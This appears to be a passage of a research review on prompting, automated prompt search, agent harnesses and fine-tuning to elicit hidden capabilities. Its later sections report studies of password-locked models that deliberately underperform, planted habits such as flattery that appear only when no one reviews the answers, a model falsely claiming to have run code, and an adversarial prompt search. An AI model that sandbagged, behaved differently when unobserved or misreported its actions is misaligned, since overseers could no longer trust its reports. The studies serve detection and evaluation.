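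In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They ran four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The agents attempted 300 tasks from popular Python projects, which had no such files, and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had provided one. An agent succeeded at a task if its changes passed all the tests.

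| File and projects | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Model-written, lesser-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Developer-written, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in the success rate was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). With Claude Code, the average cost of a task in the lesser-known projects was $1.15 without a file, $1.33 with a model-written file and $1.30 with the developers' own.

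The instruction files changed what the agents did. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the cost. But descriptions of the code's layout didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes more than once, when its text was already in the prompt.

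The study's design left the files little to add. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each task from the lesser-known projects as a detailed specification, because many of the original descriptions were too vague to test. These specifications supplied much of what a user would normally have to explain. Passing the tests also doesn't show whether the code follows the project's style, which is one of the main things developers use the files to explain. A later review, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), lists this study and a follow-up with two agents, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), under null or conflicting results.

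Another test found large gains from written instructions. A *skill* is a folder of instructions for a certain kind of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. An agent opens it when it seems relevant. For *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 87 tasks in eight fields, along with skills curated by experts, and tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

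For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before it started on the task.

| Agent and model | Success without skills | Change with expert-curated skills | Change with the agent's own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

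The models' lack of the experts' knowledge is probably part of the explanation, since some of the skills the agents wrote contained errors stated with confidence. But sometimes the agent never opened the skill it had written, and writing it took effort away from the task.

The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than most users would see. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raised the average. They also supplied the agents with the right skills. In ordinary use, an agent has to choose from whatever library its user has installed, as *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out. However, Li and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of the skills. Contributors had to provide methods for a whole class of problems, and automated checks looked for file names, numbers and commands that would reveal a solution.

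The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In both, text that a model wrote for itself or for another agent did not help. Such text can contain only what the model learned in training or could find out, and an agent with access to the code can find out a lot. Human-written text helped most where training was least likely to have covered the procedure. With skills, success rose from 42.0% to 70.8% in the natural sciences, but only from 37.6% to 49.2% in software engineering, which has far more examples in the training data.

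An added instruction is therefore most useful when the agent can't discover the information and its default would be wrong. A laboratory's signal-processing procedure may qualify, and so may a rule that the project never deletes customer records. A list of folders doesn't, because the agent can list them itself, and the user pays for it to read the same information twice. Unneeded instructions can also do harm by making the agent run extra checks or by competing with more important requirements, as happened when Yang and colleagues stated 19 requirements at once. In SkillsBench, skills with no more than three parts did better than larger collections.

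Knowing what to put in such a file is a valuable skill, but it is mostly knowledge of the work. Once the file exists, a colleague who knows nothing about prompting can get the same benefit from it.

### Models that ask

The shop owner wouldn't have to foresee any of the problems with the customer list if the model responded first with clarifying questions about them. Such questions could therefore replace part of the user's skill, provided the model detects that something is missing.

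Models often answer a request when they could ask for clarification. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before replying, giving them each request a piece at a time. The models attempted an answer in 44.2% of their replies and asked for clarification in 40.7%. Not every attempt was premature, because the model may have all the information it needs by the end of a conversation.

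Training can make models better at deciding when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to do this and tested it on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. The agent asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions, and it chose correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. The second figure is more informative because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure.

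There is also evidence that the answers are useful. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) has coding agents work with a simulated user who can tell them more about the problem. When the experimenters removed that user after the opening message, performance fell significantly across models. But *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analysed 700 incomplete software requests, warns that excess questions can waste the user's time without improving the result, partly because the answers can fill the prompt with irrelevant material.

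Agents may also fail to notice the gaps that matter. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) checked what agents had established before writing code against a list of what they needed to know. They did best on the general aim and scope of a request. Codex covered only 41.9% of the points about what the data meant, and Claude Code covered 54.2% of the points about code structure, its weakest area. The shop owner's rules about duplicates and missing phone numbers are points about data, so a user who understands the data still has an advantage.

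Most of these experiments use a simulated user that has the complete instructions and can answer any question they cover, which makes asking look easier than it is. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones and found that the simulations were poor at reproducing the misunderstandings and other friction that real people introduce. It warns that tests with simulated users may be too optimistic. Real users may misread a question, give up halfway or not know the answer, and patients may leave out a symptom because they don't realise it matters.

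## Automated prompt search and the software around the model

When rewording a prompt doesn't help, the person rewording it may lack skill. Researchers can remove human skill as a factor by having software write prompts, test them on questions with known answers and keep the best. The resulting improvement is a minimum estimate of how much rewording can help on a task, because the search may have missed a better prompt.

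### How a search works

Suppose a help desk wants a model to sort messages into "urgent" and "routine", and has 300 old messages that its staff labelled by hand. The procedure in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) is typical. Applied to this job, it would go roughly as follows:

1. Split the messages into 100 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing.
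2. Run a short starting prompt on the training messages and collect the ones the model gets wrong.
3. Give a language model the prompt and these failures, with the correct labels, and ask for several revised prompts.
4. Score each revision on the validation messages and keep the best.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the winner, for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Run the final prompt once on the test messages.

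The first two rounds might produce these prompts:

| Round | Prompt | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Label this message urgent or routine. | 71% |
| 1 | The same, plus: Anything that mentions money is urgent. | 68% |
| 1 | The same, plus: Judge by what has stopped working, not by how upset the writer sounds. | 82% |
| 2 | The 82% prompt, plus: A fault that affects only one person is routine. | 86% |

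On the test messages, the last prompt might score 83% and the starting prompt 70%. The last prompt's fall from 86% to 83% reflects selection bias, which held-out tests are meant to detect.

Much of the 13-point gain in this example came from information the prompt had lacked, since the search recovered rules that the staff had been following without writing them down. The gains from an automated search therefore don't all come from eliciting abilities the model already had.

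### From APE to GEPA

*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) describes the early methods APE and OPRO as using a language model purely to generate prompts. The model wrote many instructions, and the software kept those that scored highest. DSPy, a programming framework, extended the idea to systems built from several prompts. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes two DSPy optimizers that learn only from scores. BootstrapFewShot runs the system on training examples and adds the successful runs to the prompt as few-shot examples. MIPROv2 also proposes instructions, then searches for the best combination of instructions and examples.

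GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) improves prompts using the text from each run as well as the score. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *GEPA* that a score alone discards the text a failed run produces, such as the model's reasoning and any error messages. In each round, GEPA picks a prompt from a pool and runs it on a few training examples. A language model then reads this text, the scores and any written feedback, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt beats the old one on those examples, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

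A search that always revises its current best prompt tends to get stuck. Suppose prompt A solves validation questions 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only question 4, and prompt C solves questions 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A solves everything C does, but keeps B because no other prompt solves question 4. It then picks the next prompt to revise at random, in proportion to the number of questions on which each prompt is among the best, so A has a three in four chance of being picked. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, about twice the gain from always revising the best prompt.

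The full test covered six tasks and two models. The table shows scores on unseen questions before and after the search, and the number of trial runs. A trial run is one attempt at one example. Agrawal and colleagues report the number of trial runs alongside the Qwen results.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 Mini | Trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 → 62.3 | 38.0 → 69.0 | 6,871 |
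| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 → 52.3 | 46.3 → 51.7 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private data) | 80.8 → 91.9 | 78.6 → 94.5 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 → 38.6 | 47.8 → 52.7 | 3,593 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 → 32.0 | 49.3 → 59.3 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 → 52.0 | 58.2 → 64.1 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 → 54.9 | 53.0 → 65.2 | 3,936 |

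The searches used most of their trial runs to choose between prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 runs on training examples to reach their best ones. For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, using 24,000 runs per task. This raised Qwen's average by only 3.7 points, although GRPO beat GEPA on AIME-2025.

HotpotQA accounts for over 40% of the total gain with GPT-4.1 Mini, and the starting prompt helps to explain why. The system searches for documents twice, and its prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." A person given only that sentence wouldn't know what the query was for either. GEPA's version explains that the first search covered part of the question and the new query should look for what is missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a parish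 and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. The system's developers already knew this, so part of the gain comes from telling the model what its task was.

Breaking a prompt seems easier than improving one. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and had it search for instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail on AIME-2025. It found a prompt that mixed trivia about honey and dolphins with the rules for formatting the answer, which lowered accuracy from 76% to 10%. GPT-5 Mini ended most of its replies by copying the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

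### Searches on newer models

Lesort and colleagues tested six prompt optimizers on eight models, using chess puzzles because software can check the moves with little computation. They searched for prompts on 559 puzzles and tested them on another 559. The starting prompt was "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Four models improved significantly with at least one optimizer. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, going from 26.3% to 33.9%. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 didn't improve significantly with any optimizer, and BootstrapFewShot lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

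The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55.4% with the starting prompt and medium reasoning effort. Its lead over Flash Lite was nearly four times as large as the best gain from any prompt search. The better puzzle prompts didn't significantly improve the models' moves when they played from ordinary opening positions.

The two target models that wrote at length before each move, GPT-5.6 Luna (about 1,500 tokens) and Muse Spark (about 8,200), didn't improve significantly. Flash Lite, which improved most, had been answering in about 14 tokens. Similarly, step-by-step instructions do little for models that already reason. But GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't improve either, even though they answered in about 12 tokens.

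In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two open reasoning models. On mathematics problems, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. They attribute DeepSeek's gain mainly to more answers being complete and readable by the scoring software. On HotpotQA, where GEPA had made its largest gains in 2025, it helped neither model, and with Qwen it returned the starting prompt. This version of the test gives the model the relevant paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones, so there is no second search for paragraphs that a prompt could explain.

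Giummarra and colleagues also tried SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a file of instructions. It raised Qwen's HotpotQA score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the questions used for selection. But on new questions, the model scored 3.2 points lower with the edited file than with the starting prompt.

Few experiments optimize prompts for the strongest current models, but Singhal and colleagues used two strong models to write prompts for a smaller one, GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each read ten of its graded attempts and wrote a prompt to correct its mistakes. On the Enigmata puzzles, GPT-OSS-20B scored about 35% with the ordinary prompt, 44.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts and 41.4% with Opus 5's. Singhal and colleagues then trained a model with only 9 billion parameters to write prompts, rewarding it for how well they worked. Its prompts raised the score to 51.6%, so prompt searches that use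 frontier models can still miss some of the available gain.

The conditions favoured prompting, however. GPT-OSS-20B ran at low reasoning effort, and Singhal and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks on which more effort raises its score a lot. A user might get much of the same improvement by raising the effort setting. Improvement also levelled off quickly. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 revised their own prompts after seeing new mistakes, neither gained more than 3 points on any of the three benchmarks.

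### People against the search

*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, compares an expert prompt engineer with DSPy, a tool that optimizes prompts automatically. The engineer tried to get a model to detect "entrapment", a feeling of being trapped, in people's posts. The engineer's prompt contained a definition, an instruction to count only explicit statements, and an email about the task. Including the email twice improved performance, so the engineer also tried including it three times and replacing the names in it with random ones. DSPy then produced a prompt that did much better on the test set than any of the engineer's.

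That was one engineer on one task, but the duplicated email suggests why software has an advantage. Nothing in the prompt's meaning explains why a second copy should help. The engineer, like the software, was searching by trial and error, and a program can run more trials than a person can.

The advantage may disappear when the search starts from a good human prompt. In a pilot by Giummarra and colleagues, neither GEPA nor SkillOpt improved a prompt that a person had already tuned. Partly for this reason, the researchers used one-line starting prompts in the main experiment. Lesort and colleagues also started from a minimal prompt and didn't test whether the search could beat the best human prompts. Gains measured from such minimal prompts therefore overstate what a search would add to a competent person's work.

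Most developers still write their own prompts. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 53 deployed AI agents and found that people had written 79% of the prompts, often with a model's help, and that only 9% came from an optimizer.

### Thirty-eight ways to ask for a forecast

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested prompting on a task with no fixed procedure. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude 3.5 models for the probability of 100 events, such as whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. The outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked for a percentage and nothing more, and 37 others added advice. The measure was the Brier score:

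BS = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − o_i)²

Here p_i is the forecast probability and o_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, only slightly better than always answering 50%.

| Advice in the prompt | Change in Brier score |
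|---|---|
| Imagine 100 similar cases and say how often the event occurs | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Emotional appeal | +0.004 |
| Offer of a tip | +0.006 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last two changes had statistically significant effects, and both made the forecasts worse. A simpler analysis, which did not account for repeated questions and models, found small benefits from three prompts, including the two about frequencies.

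The Bayesian prompt made the models' forecasts bolder, on average 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. Bolder forecasts score worse unless they are based on better information. If an event is really a coin toss, forecasting 70% instead of 50% worsens the average score from 0.25 to 0.29. Boldness can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning made forecasts almost as bold as the propose-and-select prompt did without worsening the scores.

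In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the most promising advice and added prompts from earlier research and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools. They also tested the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of the 18 new prompts significantly improved the forecasts, and one written by expert forecasters made them worse by 0.023. All of these models are old, and the researchers didn't repeatedly revise the prompts using scored forecasts, so a search like GEPA might have found a prompt that helped. But rewording a prompt can't supply information about events after the model's training ended, which is often what a forecaster most needs.

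### Where there is room, and for which model

Giummarra and colleagues call the gain from the best possible prompt *headroom*. Unlike the elicitation gap, it covers only changes to the prompt's text, and it includes prompts that nobody has found yet, so it can't be measured directly. The experiments suggest that headroom is small when a model already scores near the maximum. In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026), optimization added about 2.5 points to GPT-4.1 Mini's score on a set of law-school logic questions, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was already close to 90% and had little left to gain. Headroom also seems small on problems beyond the model's ability, such as the hardest chess puzzles in the test by Lesort and colleagues.

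Prompt search is most promising for tasks in between, where the model sometimes succeeds and the starting prompt leaves out a rule, a format or a useful method. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) applied DSPy to five practical tasks. Accuracy at judging prompts against a criterion rose from 46.2% to 64.0%, while a system for blocking unwanted requests gained very little. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) reports one of the larger gains, an average of 16.5 points over unoptimized prompts on eight benchmarks, using a method that also writes new training examples.

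Even a real gain in accuracy can include many newly wrong answers. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In five of nine tests, total changes were at least five times the net change. In one case, 17 answers changed for a net difference of one.

An optimized prompt may also fail on another model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimized for each of 11 models on the other ten, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. In chess, Lesort and colleagues found 31 gains and 16 losses among 49 pairs of models. The prompt that gave Flash Lite its large gain lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's prompts worked very well on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used in the search, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with a hand-written request to reason step by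 step.

This is to be expected from a process that corrects one model's mistakes. If a model keeps overlooking checks in chess, the search will add a reminder about them, which only lengthens the prompt for a model that never overlooked them. Facts about the task should transfer better, because every model needs them. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen, and its average score rose by 9 points. Half of that gain came from HotpotQA, where the prompt explained the purpose of the second document search.

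A better prompt also doesn't make a small model perform as well as a large one. *HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to improve Claude Haiku 4.5's detection of invented citations, but Claude Opus 4.7 with the default prompt still caught far more of them at a similar false-alarm rate.

### What the harness keeps

The harness controls which parts of the history, including the model's own reasoning, go into each new prompt, so it determines what information from earlier steps is available to the model. This can matter a great deal in a task with hundreds of steps, though it may hardly matter for a single question.

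ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of moves with a human baseline. If a model works out on its tenth move that a certain button rotates a wall, and the harness discards that reasoning, the model may have to work out what the button does again on its eleventh.

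OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the software around GPT-5.6 Sol affected its score. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving a record of the moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI switched on two settings, one that retains the reasoning and one, called *compaction*, that summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI sells the service that offers these settings, so it has an interest in the result, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since made a similar comparison.

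In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that aren't public:

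| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and the gap was at least 35 points at every effort level. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points above its best in the Standard harness. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

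Some coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. It keeps the Standard harness because shared conditions allow direct comparison between companies, and because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to manage with its own notes.

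None of this depended on a user's phrasing, since nobody was talking to Astra during the games. The Provider Adapter added material to the prompts that Astra had produced itself, and a user couldn't have typed the hidden reasoning back in because OpenAI doesn't show it. The lower score therefore understated what Astra could do, and engineers raised it by changing what the software kept. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so people who use those products benefit whatever they write. On a long task, two people can get very different results from the same model because they use different software, and they could easily mistake this for a difference in prompting skill.

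## Capabilities that training brings out and prompting does not

No number of failed prompts can prove that a model lacks a capability, so researchers also use fine-tuning as a test. If a model can write a working program only after training on five solved examples, it must already have had most of the necessary ability, but if it needs five million, the ability probably came from the training. Researchers have tested the two assumptions behind this reasoning, that light training reliably brings out existing abilities and that it doesn't create new ones.

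### Planting a skill and recovering it

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a secret password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, such a model looks incapable. Because the researchers know it has the skill, they can check whether a method recovers that skill without using the password.

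Greenblatt and colleagues count only "reasonable" prompts as evidence of a capability, which rules out, for example, pasting a French–English dictionary into a translation test. The password is reasonable because it contains nothing about the task. Anyone who typed it, by chance or by copying it, would get far better answers than other users. Something similar can happen by accident. The researchers mention an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

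The main experiments tested models with about 7 billion weights on writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less information and is easier to memorise.

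Training also unlocked skills that the demonstrations didn't cover. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, and recovery usually spread to other subjects even when each had its own password. Training worked less well when the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, which often gets such problems wrong. The models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their level with the password, however many demonstrations they saw.

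The MMLU experiment also allows a limited comparison with few-shot prompting. Every prompt contained one correctly solved question, which didn't unlock the skill, while training on a few hundred correct answers did. This comparison is biased against prompting, because the researchers had trained the locked model to answer badly despite the example. Greenblatt and colleagues say their models are a poor fit for evaluating prompting methods, since they made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts.

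Evaluators don't always have good demonstrations, particularly if the model is better at the task than they are. They can instead use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 answers from each round. This recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at these problems that there were few good answers to reinforce, and a model that produced random tokens learned nothing.

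One objection is that a lock added by fine-tuning may be shallow, and so easy to undo. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, give some reason to think so. They studied small transformers whose workings they could inspect. In one experiment, they took a model that could count a's and fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same amount. If there are always two more b's than a's, the model can keep counting a's and add two, which gives the wrong answer, 5, for a string with three of each. They found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" of this kind around an existing ability. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, could restore the original ability.

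Greenblatt and colleagues addressed the objection with tiny models that apply a sequence of simple functions to some numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later, but the number was still small. However, the planted skills may have been easier to bring out than real hidden skills that a model picked up incidentally, because the researchers had just trained them to a high level. Even so, if good demonstrations and careful fine-tuning also fail, that is much stronger evidence that the capability is missing than any number of failed prompts.

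### How small a change is enough

Recovering a planted skill doesn't show that fine-tuning only recovers skills. When a model improves after training on a natural task, it may have learned something new. Researchers can make new learning less likely by limiting how much the training can change the model.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports what happens when only a few randomly chosen weights, or *parameters*, can change. The measure is

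share of gap recovered = (score with few parameters trained − original score) / (score after full fine-tuning − original score)

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted this relationship for models of different sizes and families, including reasoning models.

A small change to a model's parameters suggests that training elicited an ability the model already had. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. Two sentences couldn't teach a beginner to solve exam problems, but they could tell someone who already knew the subject to show their working and put the answer in a box.

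Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the change smaller still. They replaced each affected weight matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ(Σ_i v_i P_i)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W, and the P_i are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers v_i, which many layers can share. With 13 of these numbers, the whole update takes 26 bytes. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The average covers six benchmarks, including MATH 500 and the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

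| Parameters trained | MATH 500 | AIME 2024 | Average | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% | 0% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% | 87% |
| 100,352 | 78.0% | 16.7% | 54.6% | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 100% |

In a separate experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training 13 parameters raised the same model's score from 76% to 91%. But elsewhere Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, a figure they took from an earlier study. The two tests may have used different prompts or different methods of extracting the answers. If so, most of the 15-point gain could come from the model learning something as simple as stating its answer in the expected form.

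Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already stores the knowledge and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. They caution that all their tests were in mathematics, and that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, in which case the few trained parameters may be bringing out memorised solutions rather than a general ability to reason.

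### Counting the bits

Counting parameters is a crude way to measure learning, because a trained parameter can carry a lot of useful information or none. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures that information directly.

They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model. Alice has the training questions and their answers, but Bob has only the questions. Alice sends him the answers one at a time, and after each one they both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. An answer the model expects is cheap to send. If the model gives the correct answer probability p, sending it costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is one half and nothing when the model is certain. The *excess description length*, or EDL, is

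EDL = Σ_i ℓ_i − n × L

Here ℓ_i is the loss on answer i of the model trained on all the previous answers, n is the number of answers, and L is the finished model's average loss per answer on new questions. Subtracting n × L removes what the finished model still can't predict, leaving the information that the model absorbed from the training data and can use on new questions.

Suppose an invented alphabet has 64 symbols, and the training data shows each symbol ten times with the label "yes" or "no". The model initially gives the two labels equal probability and learns as much as possible from each example.

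| What determines the label | Cost of the 640 training labels | Cost of 640 new labels afterwards | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the symbol contains a loop (the model can already see loops, but doesn't know which label means "loop") | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| An arbitrary choice, fixed for each symbol | 64 bits | 0 bits | 64 bits |
| A new coin toss every time | 640 bits | 640 bits | 0 bits |

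With loops, the model can work out every other label from the first, so the training elicits an ability it already had. Arbitrary labels have to be taught symbol by symbol, because knowing one doesn't help the model predict the next. The final accuracy is perfect in both cases, and only the EDL distinguishes them. With coin tosses there is nothing general to learn, so the EDL is zero however long the training lasts.

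Real tasks can resemble the loop example. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and a single example may be enough to show which kind of answer the user wants.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Reaching comparable performance took orders of magnitude less information through elicitation than through teaching, and in many cases a few bits in a single example brought out much of what a model could do. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

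The measure has no natural threshold between elicitation and teaching. It also depends on the training procedure, since an inefficient one needs more examples to extract the same rule. A model learning a new answer format improves quickly at first, which can look like elicitation of the skill being tested. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

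### Hidden habits

The same approach can reveal what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. An earlier large search had found prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested whether training could reveal this difference without the special prompts. They fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of each behaviour while letting only a random fraction p of the trainable weights change. Then they calculated

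R = (behaviour score with fraction p trained) / (behaviour score with all trainable weights trained)

Training 5% of the weights gave an R of 0.64 for claiming to have run code and 0.00 for each of the two control behaviours. The fraction has to be chosen carefully because the model learns nothing if too few weights are trained, and training all of them removes the difference.

Kane and colleagues also planted a different bad habit, such as flattering the user or leaving out risks, in each of five small models. Each habit appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. Ten prompting attacks, each with 100 responses per model, did not distinguish these models from controls without the habit. Training 5% of the weights did distinguish them, because the models with a hidden habit learned to show it openly faster than the controls did.

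A low R doesn't mean that a model lacks a capability. In another test, Gemma3-27b-it, which was known to express distress in long conversations, needed a smaller share of the weights to learn that behaviour than to learn to answer English questions in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence. Gemma can presumably write Greek, but it doesn't usually answer English questions that way. The zeros for Qwen are also ambiguous. Its developers may have trained it not to abuse users or recommend drugs, so the zeros could reflect resistance to those behaviours rather than the absence of a hidden tendency. The Greek and bird controls are less open to this objection. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit, so its practical value is uncertain.

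### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning?

Developers use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, and these models get many more problems right. One explanation is that the training gives them new reasoning abilities. Another is that the original model already produced the right reasoning now and then, and the training makes it more frequent. A single attempt at each problem can't distinguish the two, so researchers use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

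pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The benchmark score is the average over all the problems. In practice p is unknown, so researchers collect n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With three right answers out of ten, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no right answer, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

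The next table shows how the explanations would differ on an invented benchmark of ten problems.

| Chance of success on each attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before training: 10% on all ten problems | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| Model A after training: 90% on six, 0% on four | 54% | 60% | 60% |
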